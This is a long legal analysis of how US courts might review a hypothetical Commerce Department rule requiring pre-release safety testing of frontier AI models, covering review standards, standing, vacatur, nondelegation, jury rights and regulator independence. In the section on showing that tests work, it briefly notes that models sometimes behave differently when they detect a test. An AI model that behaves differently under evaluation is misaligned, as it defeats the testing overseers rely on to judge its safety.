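The Institute for Policy Integrity (2024) found that most major rules never face a court challenge. Among those that do, the government's success rate has generally fallen since the Clinton administration. Studies of earlier presidents put it at about 70%. According to an essay in Bloomberg Law, the first Trump administration won only 23% of almost 300 cases and lost even before judges who shared its politics. Davis Noll, in *Tired of Winning*, found that agencies in those years consistently exceeded their statutory authority as well as violating required procedures, so better explanations alone would not have saved many of their policies. The Biden administration did somewhat better than Trump's, by the Institute for Policy Integrity's count.

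Figures for the second Trump administration are less useful because they mix agency rules with other policies. Legal Planet's *Environmental Rollbacks* (2025) reports that the administration lost 26 of 27 district court rulings in May 2025. But according to Fox News, appeals courts have overturned or paused such losses far more often than they did under President Biden. All these rates cover only policies that someone thought worth challenging, so they are a poor guide to the average regulation. They are a fair guide to the example rule, because at least one developer would almost certainly challenge it.

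### An unanswered comment and a 3,600-page report

Two recent Supreme Court decisions differ on how thorough an agency has to be. In *Ohio v. EPA* (June 2024), the Court suspended a plan to cut smog-forming pollution that drifts across state lines. The EPA had designed the plan for 23 states and set its limits at the point where further spending would achieve much smaller cuts. Lower courts then paused the EPA's action against 12 of those states, which produced over 70% of the emissions the plan addressed. Commenters had asked whether the same limits would make sense if some states dropped out, and five justices thought the EPA had probably acted arbitrarily because it never gave a reasoned answer. The EPA had written a clause to keep the plan in force for the remaining states, but it had not explained why the limits would still be right for them.

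Justice Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, doubted that anyone had raised this objection clearly. She also thought the EPA's method did not depend on the number of states, because the agency had calculated how far each kind of plant could cut emissions at a reasonable cost. If she was right, the Court stopped a national plan because the EPA had not answered an objection that would not have changed the plan's requirements.

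In May 2025 the Court took a much more lenient approach in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of a basin in Utah, after writing an environmental report of more than 3,600 pages. The D.C. Circuit threw out the approval because the report had not fully analysed the extra drilling and refining that the railway might encourage. The Supreme Court reversed without a dissent. Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion told judges to defer substantially to an agency's decisions about how broadly and deeply to study a subject, as long as those decisions fall within a broad zone of reasonableness. He distinguished these decisions from the legal questions in *Loper Bright*.

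An agency can follow both decisions by answering every serious objection, even briefly. The EPA lost because, in the majority's view, it had given no reasoned answer, while the railway board won because it had addressed the question and explained the limits of its analysis. Four justices, including Kavanaugh, were in both majorities. But whether an answer counts as reasoned depends on how generously a judge reads the record, as Barrett's dissent in the EPA case shows. The railway case also concerned the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study environmental effects but does not dictate what they decide. A developer would argue that judges should look harder at a rule that can keep its product off the market.

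*Ohio* suggests that the example rule would be vulnerable if the Commerce Department failed to answer a comment about the rule's scope. Suppose a developer comments that a court might exempt open-weight models, and asks whether the rule would still be worthwhile if it covered only closed ones. The department would need to explain why testing closed models has value on its own.

### The record behind a compute threshold

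To justify a threshold of 10^26 operations, the department would need test results for models of different sizes and an analysis of which models would be covered by thresholds ten times higher and ten times lower. Copying the number from the 2023 executive order would not count as a reason. The department would not have to prove that 10^26 is better than 9 × 10^25, since any numerical threshold treats similar cases near it differently.

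It would also have to deal with falling training costs. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate, two years would bring three halvings, and a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations would need only about 1.25 × 10^25. A developer could fairly ask why the department had chosen a line that dangerous models would soon slip under. Its comment might read:

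> Training operations are a poor measure of danger. Our newest model used 4 × 10^25 operations, and it does better on hacking tests than older models above your threshold. The department should choose which models to test by what they can do.

The department would fail the test if it replied only that it had considered the comment and found its threshold reasonable. An adequate answer, with imaginary figures, could be fairly short:

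> The department agrees that training operations are an imperfect measure. But nobody knows what a model can do before someone tests it, so a threshold based on capability would require testing every model. Of the 16 models in our record that showed a dangerous capability, 13 used more than 10^26 operations. A threshold of 10^25 would have caught two of the other three but covered 95 releases a year instead of 30. A threshold of 10^27 would have missed ten of the 16. We are therefore keeping 10^26. In response to this comment, we will exempt any model that shows little capability in a brief screening test, and we will review the threshold every year.

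The department admits the weakness in this answer, explains why it rejected the alternative, and compares its choice with two others. The exemption would also protect the developer of a mediocre chatbot just above the line. A judge might prefer a different threshold but would have little basis for calling this one arbitrary.

### Showing that the tests work

The department would be forbidding the sale of models that fail testing, so it would need evidence that a failing result is meaningful. It could have two evaluators test the same models separately and publish how often they disagreed. Developers would also point out that models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test, so the department would have to describe how evaluators check for this and how they handle inconclusive results.

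Some of the uncertainty can be calculated. If a model gives useful weapons advice in one attempt out of fifty, and the attempts are independent, the chance that an evaluator sees no such advice in 50 attempts is 0.98^50, or about 36%. With 200 attempts it falls below 2%. The department could use this calculation to justify requiring 200 attempts and to show how much the extra testing reduces the chance of missing such advice. It would still have to explain why it considers a rate of one in fifty dangerous.

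### Counting costs and rare disasters

The department could easily repeat the SEC's 2011 mistake when it estimates compliance costs. It might claim that the rule is cheap because the leading developers already test their models, and that it is valuable because they do not test enough. To support both claims, the department would have to separate the tests that developers already run from those the rule would add, and count only the added tests when estimating both costs and benefits.

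A trade association would probably attack the estimate for leaving out delay:

> The department's estimate that the rule will cost $60 million a year covers only the evaluators' fees. Our members' launch records, attached, show that each week of delay costs about $9 million. Only three evaluators are likely to qualify, so releases will queue for evaluation.

After the buyback ruling, the department could not ignore the attached records. It could answer, again with imaginary figures:

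> We accept these records and have added delay to our estimate. Three evaluators can each test 12 models a year, for a total of 36, and we expect 30 releases. We estimate an average delay of two weeks, which costs $18 million a release and $540 million a year. The total is now $600 million. To limit queues, a developer may release its model if the evaluator has not reported within 30 days, unless the department finds a specific danger. We considered requiring only that developers report their own test results. That would cost far less, but it would not stop the release of a model that failed.

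The department would then have to show that avoiding a catastrophe is worth $600 million a year, although nobody has a reliable probability for one. It could instead calculate how much the rule would have to reduce the risk to justify that cost. If an attack carried out with a model's help would kill 10,000 people, and the department valued each life at $13 million, roughly the figure the Department of Transportation has used, the loss would be $130 billion. The rule would break even if it cut the yearly chance of such an attack by about 0.46 percentage points, or roughly 1 in 220. For a pandemic that killed a million people, a cut of about 1 in 22,000 would be enough.

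This calculation shows how large the reduction must be, but not whether the rule would achieve it. In the buyback case the Fifth Circuit wrote that a reasoned response to uncertainty depends on both how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, and it rejected a rule that rested on the mere possibility of harm. The department would therefore need evidence that the danger is real, such as trials in which amateurs did better at risky laboratory tasks with a model's help, records of actual attacks, and structured estimates from experts that include their disagreements. The weakest argument would be that the harm is so terrible that any probability of it justifies the rule, because that reasoning would justify any rule.

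The Commerce Department's best precedent is *Baltimore Gas*, which the Supreme Court decided in the same month as *State Farm*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had assumed that radioactive waste in permanent storage would not leak, although it admitted that this was uncertain. The Court upheld the assumption and said judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. The Commission had disclosed the uncertainties and explained why it could still go ahead. If the department did the same for AI, a developer would find it hard to win by showing that experts disagree about the risk. The developer would have a better chance by identifying a specific study or objection that the department had not answered.

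## Who can sue, when, and what a court can order

A strong argument against the example rule won't help a developer that sues too early, too late or in the wrong court. If the developer wins, the court's order may protect only that developer or end the rule for the whole industry. In October 2026 the Trump administration asked the Supreme Court to bar orders that end a rule for everyone.

### Standing and finality

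A challenger has standing to sue if the rule causes it a real injury that a court order could remedy. Developers could easily show this, because the example rule stops them from selling a product. They would not have to break the rule first. Since a 1967 case about drug labels, courts have usually let companies sue when a new rule forces them to choose between expensive compliance and the risk of penalties.

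Companies can sometimes sue over a rule that does not regulate them. In June 2025 the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge the EPA's approval of California's car-emission rules, because cars that burn less fuel reduce fuel sales. Ballotpedia lists easier access to the courts for third parties among the main results of that year's term. A chipmaker could similarly argue that compulsory testing cuts its sales to AI developers.

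Safety organisations would find it harder to sue. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously held that a group of doctors could not challenge looser rules on an abortion pill that they did not prescribe. It also held that a group cannot create an injury by spending its own money to oppose a policy. An organisation that thought the example rule too weak would have to find someone the weakness had harmed.

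The agency's action must also be final, meaning that the agency has finished deciding and its decision has legal consequences. The published rule would qualify, and a letter telling a developer that its model was above the threshold probably would too. In 2012 the Court ruled that an Idaho couple did not have to wait for a fine before challenging an EPA order to restore wetlands on their building plot. A failing score from an evaluator comes from a private organisation, so the developer might have to wait until the Commerce Department acted on it before suing.

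### Choosing a judge

A company can sue a federal agency in the company's home district, in Washington, or where the events took place. A trade association can often sue in the district it prefers by adding a local member to the suit. In some Texas courthouses a single judge hears nearly every civil case, so a plaintiff who files there can effectively choose the judge. In March 2024 the federal judiciary's policy body recommended that districts assign suits with nationwide effect at random among all their judges, but the Northern District of Texas declined to change its practice.

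Both political sides file in courts they expect to be favorable. Businesses and Republican-led states filed many of their suits against the Biden administration in Texas, and President Trump's opponents often file in Massachusetts or California. In June 2026 a Massachusetts judge struck down the administration's $100,000 fee on visas for skilled workers, though another federal court had upheld it (The Regulatory Review's *Week in Review* (2026)). Challengers also return to courts they find favorable. The law firm Sidley (2026) counts six wins for its clients, mostly Texas doctors, against federal rules under a single statute on surprise medical bills.

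Most leading AI developers are based in California, but SpaceX, which signed the September accord, has its headquarters in Texas and could file suit there. Any association with a Texas member could also file there.

### How long a rule stays open to attack

The APA sets no deadline for suing, so a general six-year limit on suits against the government applies. Most courts used to count the six years from the date of the rule. *Corner Post v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2024) held that they start on the day the rule first injured the particular plaintiff.

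The case concerned a 2011 Federal Reserve rule that capped the fees banks charge shops for debit-card payments. Two North Dakota trade associations sued, arguing that the cap was too high. When the Federal Reserve objected that they had sued too late, they added a truck stop that had opened in 2018 as a plaintiff, and the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the truck stop had sued in time. In August 2025 a judge in North Dakota struck down the rule but left it in force during the appeal.

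Justice Jackson's dissent predicted a "tsunami of lawsuits". Crowell & Moring is less alarmed, noting that a late challenger can still lose, especially if a court has already upheld the rule. But new AI companies appear often, so the example rule would never be entirely safe from challenge. A start-up founded in 2035 could sue until 2041. An older company that first trained a model above 10^26 operations in 2035 could argue that it has the same deadline, because the rule had not harmed it before.

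Many regulatory statutes set much shorter limits, which run from the agency's action and which *Corner Post* therefore did not extend:

- **60 days** for national rules under the Clean Air Act, most FCC and Nuclear Regulatory Commission orders, SEC rules under its main securities-trading statute, workplace safety standards, and FTC rules under section 18.
- **120 days** for pollution limits under the Clean Water Act.

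Developers would have 60 days to challenge an FTC testing rule in court if it were issued under section 18. If the Commerce Department issued a rule under an old statute that sets no deadline for lawsuits, they would have six years from the date the rule first injured them.

A short deadline for challenging an agency's orders protects the agency less than it did before *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025). A medical practice had sued McKesson, a healthcare company, over unwanted advertising faxes. While the suit was pending, the FCC declared that the law did not cover faxes received through online services. The lower courts thought they had to accept the FCC's reading, because only an appeals court can review such orders, and only if the challenge is filed within 60 days. The Supreme Court disagreed, 6–3. It held that the trial judge in an enforcement case must decide independently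 whether the agency has read the statute correctly, unless Congress has said otherwise, as it has in the Clean Air Act.

A developer that had missed its deadline could therefore release an untested model, wait for the department to seek penalties, and then argue that the statute never covered AI. That would be reckless for a large company, but a small one that could not afford the tests might try it. The ruling deals with what statutes mean, so it is less clear whether a defendant could also argue then that the department had explained its threshold badly.

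### What a judge can order

Section 705 of the APA lets a court postpone a rule while it hears the case (WilmerHale's *United States Asks The Supreme Court To End “Universal” Preliminary Relief* (2024)). To get such a stay, a developer must show that it will probably win and that waiting for a ruling would cause it harm that the ruling could not repair. A lost product launch is a good example of such harm, since companies usually cannot recover money from the government.

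| Order | What it does | Effect on the example rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | Suspends the rule during the case | Developers may release untested models until the ruling |
| Injunction | Bars the department from enforcing the rule against the challenger | The challenger skips the tests while its rivals take them |
| Vacatur | Cancels the rule | Nobody has to test unless a higher court reverses |
| Remand without vacatur | Returns the rule for repair but leaves it in force | Testing continues while the department improves its reasons |

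In July 2024, Judge Brown issued a preliminary order against the FTC's ban on non-compete clauses. It protected only Ryan and the business groups that had joined its suit, but her final ruling covered every employer in the country.

Before 2025, judges could reach similarly broad results through universal injunctions, which stopped the government from enforcing a policy against anyone. The Supreme Court ended most of these in *Trump v. CASA*, a dispute over the President's order limiting birthright citizenship. It held, six to three, that the Judiciary Act of 1789 probably does not give courts this power, so an injunction should go no further than the plaintiffs need. But Justice Barrett left open in a footnote whether the APA separately allows courts to vacate agency action (Communications Daily's *Birthright Citizenship Ruling Could Affect Challenges to Agency Rules* (2025)), so challengers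 to agency rules could continue much as before.

### The request to curb vacatur

Section 706 of the APA tells courts to "set aside" unlawful agency action. Courts have long taken this to mean cancelling a rule. The government has argued, under administrations of both parties, that it means only that a judge should disregard the rule when deciding the case at hand. The Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) recounts a 2022 hearing at which President Biden's solicitor general made this argument and Chief Justice Roberts called it "fairly radical". The Biden administration raised it again in a student loan case in October 2024, but the Supreme Court dismissed that case in August 2025 without hearing oral argument (The Texas Lawbook).

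On 11 August 2026, in *Texas Medical Association v. HHS*, the full Fifth Circuit struck down parts of a 2021 surprise-billing rule on how insurers calculate payments to doctors. The government had warned that insurers would need a long time to redo their figures. The court answered that the Administrative Procedure Act has no "too-big-to-vacate principle" and that the agencies could choose not to enforce the law strictly while they did so.

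Judge Ho agreed with the result because precedent bound him, but he set out the case against vacatur. Section 703 of the APA lists the forms of legal action that challengers can bring, and vacatur is not among them. Broad relief also favors challengers, who have to win only once, while the government has to win everywhere. Decades of practice support vacatur, however. John Harrison, a law professor and prominent critic of vacatur, conceded in 2025 that no federal appeals court had considered the arguments against it and then rejected the remedy (Bloomberg Government's *Top Court’s Injunctions Ruling Moves Focus to Administrative Law*). Even Texas (2025), usually an ally of the administration, filed a brief defending vacatur, which the state had used repeatedly against President Biden's rules.

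On 14 October 2026 the administration petitioned the Supreme Court to decide whether the APA authorises "universal vacatur" and, if so, when. Supreme Court Report's *Department of Health and Human Services, et al. v. Texas Medical Association* (2026), a page on a site that forecasts the docket, put the chance that the justices would take the case at 76%. If they do, the government may well lose. Justices Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett have said that the arguments against vacatur deserve careful consideration, but Justice Kavanaugh has written that the APA allows it, and Chief Justice Roberts was plainly unpersuaded by the arguments against it in 2022. Kavanaugh, Roberts and the three liberal justices would make a majority. The Court could also keep vacatur while telling judges to use it less readily.

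If courts keep the power to vacate rules, one unwilling developer in one district could end compulsory testing for the whole industry. If they lose it, agencies could keep enforcing a rule against everyone except the plaintiffs, perhaps for years, as Aditya Bamzai of the University of Virginia told Reuters (Raw Story's *Trump’s new Supreme Court bid could keep unlawful rules in force* (2026)). That would help an agency regulating a million employers more than one regulating ten AI developers, who could all join the same suit. The AI regulator would still gain something, because developers content with the rule would remain bound by it. But the companies keenest to avoid testing would escape first, giving their rivals a commercial reason to sue as well.

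### A timeline for the example rule

Suppose the department publishes its proposal in January 2027, after the White House finishes reviewing the draft. Each later step takes about as long as it did in a real case.

| Step | Date | Real duration |
|---|---|---|
| Comments close | March 2027 | 60 days |
| Final rule, and first suit | April 2028 | The FTC took 15 months over its non-compete ban, and Ryan sued the same day |
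| Judge suspends the rule | July 2028 | Ten weeks in Ryan's case |
| Judge vacates the rule | January 2029 | Nine months from suit to ruling in the surprise-billing case |
| Appeals panel rules | March 2030 | 14 more months in the same case |
| Supreme Court rules | June 2031 | 17 months in *West Virginia*, shortened here to fit the Court's calendar |

The whole process takes almost four and a half years. The filing date for the surprise-billing case comes from Law360's docket, *Full 5th Circ. Invalidates Part Of No Surprises Act Rules*, and the appeal dates come from Georgetown Law's, *Texas Medical Association v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*. The full appeals court in that case then spent another 21 months reconsidering the panel's decision. A similar reconsideration here would push the Supreme Court's ruling to about 2033.

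Courts can move faster. The tariff case went from complaint to Supreme Court judgment in ten months, and the justices suspended the Clean Power Plan within four months of its publication. But a fast stay helps only the challenger. On this timeline, the example rule would not have applied to anyone before June 2031, even if the department eventually won.

A new President would also take office in January 2029, the month of the first ruling. An administration that disliked the rule could stop defending it, as the FTC did when it dropped its appeal over its non-compete rule.

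Developers release frontier models much faster than courts decide cases. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 that August and Opus 4.5 in November. It announced Mythos in April 2026 and was selling Fable 5 by June. At that pace, about one release every three months, the company would release about 16 more models between the proposal and the Supreme Court's decision. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance kept halving every eight months, it would fall about a hundredfold over the same period. A model trained with 10^24 operations could then match one that had needed 10^26 when the department wrote its threshold. The Court would be reviewing an outdated threshold, using evidence about models that hardly anyone still used.

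### Does the threat of suits slow rulemaking?

Since the early 1990s, legal scholars have argued that the prospect of litigation makes agencies slow and timid, a problem they call ossification. The classic account is *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) by Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst. They found that after court defeats in the 1970s, the federal road-safety agency largely gave up writing new standards and turned to recalling defective cars. Recalls are easier to defend in court, but each one addresses a single manufacturer's defect after it has appeared.

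In 1989 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) set workplace exposure limits for 428 toxic substances in one rule. An appeals court threw out the whole rule in 1992 because OSHA had not shown a significant risk for each substance. OSHA has since set new limits for only a handful of chemicals, and most of its limits still date from around 1971. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2012 that OSHA safety and health standards issued since 1981 had taken more than seven years on average. It attributed the delays to the demanding standard of judicial review, as well as extra procedures and shifting priorities.

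Broader studies have found less evidence of ossification. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2010) found that agencies still issued many rules reasonably quickly between 1983 and 2006. Rules subject to more procedural requirements were, if anything, finished sooner, though that effect faded with time. Their 2012 study of the Interior Department between 1950 and 1990 also found only weak and mixed evidence of ossification. William Jordan (2000) followed rules that the D.C. Circuit had sent back for poor reasoning between 1985 and 1995, and concluded that agencies mostly still achieved what they had set out to do.

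Richard Pierce replied to the Yackees that ossification affects the small number of expensive, contested rules, which disappear in an average dominated by routine ones. His objection is persuasive for AI because the example rule, with its disputed science and wealthy opponents, would resemble the limits on toxic substances far more than an ordinary Interior Department regulation. Jordan's finding is a better reason for optimism, but the problems facing the agencies he studied had not changed much by the time they rewrote their rules. All this research also misses the rules that officials never proposed for fear of losing, because nobody can count them.

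### Suits against hasty rules and against repeals

Slowing an agency down for public comment is sometimes useful. The agencies that wrote the surprise-billing rule skipped comments and told insurers to base payments on contract prices that included "ghost rates", which are prices for services a doctor never provides. Some were as low as $0. Disputes then went to arbitration 84 times as often as the agencies had expected, and doctors and other providers won more than 80% of them. When the government complained in court that it could not easily tell which services a doctor really offered, the judges replied that it could have asked. An emergency AI rule written without input from developers or evaluators could contain similar mistakes.

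Lawsuits also restrain a President who wants to use regulation for political ends. The judge in the visa case held that the fee was an unlawful tax and a rule made without public comment. This check has mattered more since June 2026, when the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the President may dismiss FTC commissioners at will. Jacob Sullum argues in the magazine Reason that judges can still limit agencies under presidential control by applying the major questions doctrine and interpreting statutes independently. Under the example rule, an administration could approve only evaluators friendly to its favoured companies, and the companies it shut out would need a court to stop it.

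Challengers can use the same tools against deregulation, but limits on vacatur could hurt them badly. Nachmany (2025), in *Vacatur as Complete Relief*, warns that if "set aside" means only ignoring a rule in an enforcement case, people whom the rule does not regulate may have no remedy. The truck stop in *Corner Post* was in that position because the fee rule bound banks. Anyone challenging a careless repeal of the example rule would be too, because the government would not be enforcing anything against them and a judge could hardly restore compulsory testing for one plaintiff alone. Narrower relief would therefore help rules survive suits by regulated companies, but it would also shield repeals from suits by almost anyone else.

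Vacatur can also help an administration that wants to deregulate. Judge Reed O'Connor in northern Texas recently struck down a 2024 immigration regulation at the joint request of Texas and the Justice Department, which had issued the regulation (Executive Functions). This let the department avoid notice and comment, as the SEC would have done if a court had struck down its climate rule. An administration that opposed the example rule could likewise join a friendly state or developer in asking a court to strike it down.

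An agency's court victory can also be undone after a change of government. The D.C. Circuit upheld the Biden administration's efficiency rules for gas appliances in November 2025. The Trump administration then told the Supreme Court that the rules rested on a legal error (Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court tosses DC Circuit ruling on Biden's gas appliance rules*). In *American Gas Association v. Department of Energy* (2026), the justices set aside the appeals court's judgment and sent the case back for that court to consider the government's new position.

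## Constitutional limits that a new statute cannot remove

Congress could fix most of the defects described so far by passing a clearer law. It could even write the compute threshold into the statute, since courts do not require legislators to give reasons for their choices as they require agencies to.

Constitutional limits bind Congress too. Suppose it enacted the example rule as a testing statute:

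> No developer may release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations until an evaluator approved by the Secretary of Commerce certifies that it is safe. The Secretary may fine any developer that breaks this rule.

Once the statute passed, a developer could no longer argue that the department lacked authorization, but it could still argue that Congress had given away its lawmaking power, that the fines denied it a jury trial, or that the rule restricted its speech. The President would also control the officials who ran the scheme, even if the statute said they were independent.

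### How much Congress must decide itself

The nondelegation doctrine requires Congress to supply an "intelligible principle" when it delegates power. The Supreme Court has struck down only two federal laws for lacking one, both in 1935. One of them let the President approve codes of "fair competition" for almost any industry. Since then the Court has accepted instructions as loose as one to license broadcasters in the "public interest, convenience, or necessity".

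In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected an attempt to tighten the test. Telephone companies must pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The FCC sets the rate every quarter, and in early 2022 it was 25.2% of the revenue subject to the charge. Consumers' Research, a nonprofit, argued that these payments were taxes and that Congress had to set a numerical cap on them.

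Six justices disagreed. Justice Kagan pointed out that a law letting the FCC collect up to $5 trillion would pass the group's test, while a law with tight limits expressed in words would fail it. Congress had told the FCC to raise what was "sufficient" for the subsidies, which sets both a minimum and a maximum. It had also restricted the subsidies to services that are affordable, essential and already bought by most households.

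Kagan added that Congress must give more guidance when a power affects the whole economy than when it concerns a technical detail, such as the definition of a country grain elevator. The power to keep frontier models off the market is probably closer to the first kind, although few companies would need a certificate. The testing statute's only guidance is the word "safe". Courts have accepted vaguer words, so the statute would probably survive, but a judge might narrow it. In 1980 four justices read the workplace-safety law as covering only "significant" risks, partly because the law might otherwise have delegated too much power. A court could similarly decide that only a significant danger makes a model unsafe.

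Congress gave much more guidance in the 2020 law that phases down hydrofluorocarbons, the climate-warming refrigerants. The D.C. Circuit's *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025) sets out the schedule that Congress wrote into the law. It caps production and consumption as a share of a past baseline:

| Years | Cap |
|---|---|
| 2020–2023 | 90% |
| 2024–2028 | 60% |
| 2029–2033 | 30% |
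| 2034–2035 | 20% |
| 2036 onwards | 15% |

The EPA hands out allowances up to the cap, and companies may trade them. The agency had divided the allowances by each company's market share between 2011 and 2019. Choice Refrigerants, a small company that reclaims these chemicals and invents blends of them, complained that Congress had never explained how the EPA should divide the allowances among companies. It did not challenge the schedule.

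A unanimous panel upheld the law in August 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Skips Challenge to Federal Agency Power*, the judges reasoned that Congress had enacted a "detailed program" and left the EPA to decide how to allocate the allowances. Congress had also copied the design of earlier schemes for chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that backed the company, objects that the court took its guiding rule from a different statute, which the 2020 law never mentions. That is a fair criticism of the reasoning, but the EPA could not change the total, the timetable or the goal, and dividing up a fixed total is a much smaller power than setting it.

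On 22 June 2026, the Supreme Court refused without explanation to hear the company's appeal (Clark (2026), in *Supreme Court rebuffs bid to curb EPA climate authority*). The company had asked the justices to modify or replace the intelligible-principle test, as Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review HFC Reduction Law* reports. A refusal does not endorse the ruling below. Still, the Court takes a case if four justices want it, so Gorsuch, Thomas and Alito, who had dissented in the FCC case, either lacked a fourth vote or did not want this case. An essay on the administrative law blog Notice & Comment argues that the Court is losing interest in the doctrine because the end of Chevron deference and the major questions doctrine already address its worries about delegation.

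An AI statute could not follow the refrigerant law very closely. In 2020 Congress could decide how much of a known chemical to allow in 2036, but nobody can predict how much computing power a dangerous model will need by then. Congress would therefore have to give the Commerce Department more discretion than it gave the EPA.

The D.C. Circuit also said that if the company had won, the ban on producing the chemicals without an allowance would have been invalid too. There would have been no lawful way to hand out allowances, and Congress would not have wanted a ban that nobody could comply with. For the same reason, a court that struck down the Secretary's power to approve evaluators would probably strike down the whole ban on untested releases.

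### Evaluators with the final word

Congress has less freedom when it gives power to private bodies. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set rules for the rest of the industry, because they would be governing their own competitors. Four years later it upheld a revised scheme in which producers made proposals and a federal agency could approve, reject or change them.

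The FCC's fund survived on the same ground. A private company estimates the fund's costs and revenues, which determine the rate, but the FCC can revise the estimates. The rate counts as approved if the FCC makes no change within 14 days of publishing it.

The testing statute would be vulnerable here because the evaluator's certificate decides whether a model may go on sale, and the Secretary only chooses the evaluators. A developer with a failing score could argue that a private firm had banned its product, and the argument would be stronger if that firm also worked for a rival. Congress could fix this by giving the department the power to review and change any result. The FCC ruling suggests that the department could then let most results stand, as long as it kept real control.

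### Fines and the right to a jury

The Seventh Amendment preserves jury trials in "suits at common law", which roughly means the kinds of cases English courts of law once heard. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Securities and Exchange Commission had accused George Jarkesy, a hedge-fund manager, of misleading investors, tried the case before its own judge, and imposed a $300,000 penalty. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that he was entitled to a jury in federal court. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the penalty mattered most, because its purpose was to punish. The charge also closely resembled common-law fraud.

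Justice Sotomayor warned in her dissent that the ruling might threaten more than 200 statutes under which agencies impose penalties. The Court limited the ruling's reach on 4 June 2026, when it upheld the FCC's system of fines by eight votes to one. The FCC had fined four mobile carriers, including AT&T ($57 million) and Verizon ($47 million), for failing to protect data on their customers' locations. The justices upheld the system because an FCC fine is not binding at first. A company can refuse to pay, and the Justice Department then has five years to sue. A jury hears the evidence afresh, without deferring to the FCC. Until the government wins, no interest accrues and the FCC may not hold the unpaid fine against the company.

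The carriers had replied that no company wants to defy its main regulator. Chief Justice Roberts compared their position to that of criminal defendants, who often give up a jury trial by pleading guilty. The comparison settles the legal point, but a developer fined under the testing statute would still be under pressure to pay, because it would soon need the same department to accept the results for its next model.

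Whether the department could collect a fine without a jury would depend on the charge. In 1977 the Supreme Court allowed the Occupational Safety and Health Administration to fine employers for unsafe workplaces through its own proceedings, because the common law had no such offence. *Jarkesy* left that decision standing, and releasing an untested model also has no obvious common-law equivalent. But a developer accused of faking its test results would be in much the same position as Jarkesy. The exception for "public rights", which lets agencies decide some disputes without a jury, also covers foreign commerce, so fines for breaking export controls might be less open to challenge than fines under a domestic testing law.

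The jury right would not stop the department from keeping a model off the market. A court order to halt a release does not normally require a jury, because judges sitting alone have historically granted such orders. The right would, however, slow the department's enforcement. Press reports exposed the carriers' practices in 2018, the FCC imposed its fines in 2024, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2026. A developer might earn billions from a model before a jury considered whether the company should have released it. The department would also depend on the Justice Department's willingness to sue, unless Congress let it bring its own cases.

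### Can an AI regulator be independent?

Congress has often given technical regulation to commissions whose members the President could dismiss only for misconduct or neglect. It set up the Federal Trade Commission this way in 1914, with five commissioners serving seven-year terms. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

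The Supreme Court ruled against Rebecca Slaughter, a dismissed FTC commissioner, in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), overruling a 1935 precedent by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one President, who must be able to dismiss the people exercising it for him. He counted the FTC's work as executive, including making binding rules, deciding cases against companies and filing lawsuits for the government. Justice Sotomayor wrote in dissent that Congress and Presidents had agreed for well over a century to keep some decisions at a distance from politics, including those on nuclear energy and hazardous chemicals.

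On the same day, the justices voted 5–4 in *Trump v. Cook* to preserve job protection for the Federal Reserve's governors, according to Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026). Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes the ruling as narrow, finding that the administration had not let the governor, Lisa Cook, argue her case. The Federal Reserve's exception rests on a long tradition of keeping monetary policy independent. The Court did not decide how much executive power the Federal Reserve may use while its governors keep this protection, according to Jones Day's *SCOTUS* (2026).

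Mukunda (2026), in *AI has no future without credible regulation*, concludes that an AI regulator cannot qualify for independence from the President, because AI is too new to have a long tradition. He thinks the industry needs an expert, apolitical agency, since companies can plan around strict rules but not around rules that change every four years. Roberts's objection to such independence is that voters cannot hold a President responsible for officials he may not dismiss. Justice Gorsuch, concurring, adds that independence was partly a myth. William Humphrey, the commissioner whose dismissal led to the 1935 case, seems to have owed his post more to party loyalty than to expertise.

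Gorsuch's history gives good reason to doubt that commissions were ever neutral, but it does little to address the practical worry that a President could dismiss an official because a favoured company's AI model had failed its test. The threat of dismissal alone might be enough to influence the official. Career staff are also at risk. Mukunda reports that in February 2026 the administration finished a policy that would let it remove job protection from 50,000 career civil servants, though opponents are challenging it in court.

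Roberts left a small opening by citing an earlier case that distinguished the power to enforce the law from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may simply help Congress legislate. A laboratory that tested models and published its findings might fit that description, and Congress could perhaps protect its director from removal. But the laboratory could not license or fine anyone, and it might have to work for Congress rather than the Commerce Department.

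Developers would gain little by challenging an agency head's protection from dismissal. Judges who find such a protection unconstitutional usually strike that clause and leave the agency in place. The Supreme Court also held in 2021 that an agency's past decisions are not void merely because its head had unlawful protection. The testing statute would not raise the problem, because Presidents have always been able to dismiss the Commerce Secretary. The ruling against these protections hurts people who wanted a regulator that no President could pressure.

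The ruling on private bodies adds to this effect, because the department must have final authority over its evaluators. The President now has final authority over the heads of any agency that Congress might choose to supervise them. Gorsuch warns that a President who controls every regulator can use several of them at once against a disfavoured business. A developer under such pressure would have to rely on arbitrary-and-capricious review, or on a retaliation claim like the one Anthropic won in California.

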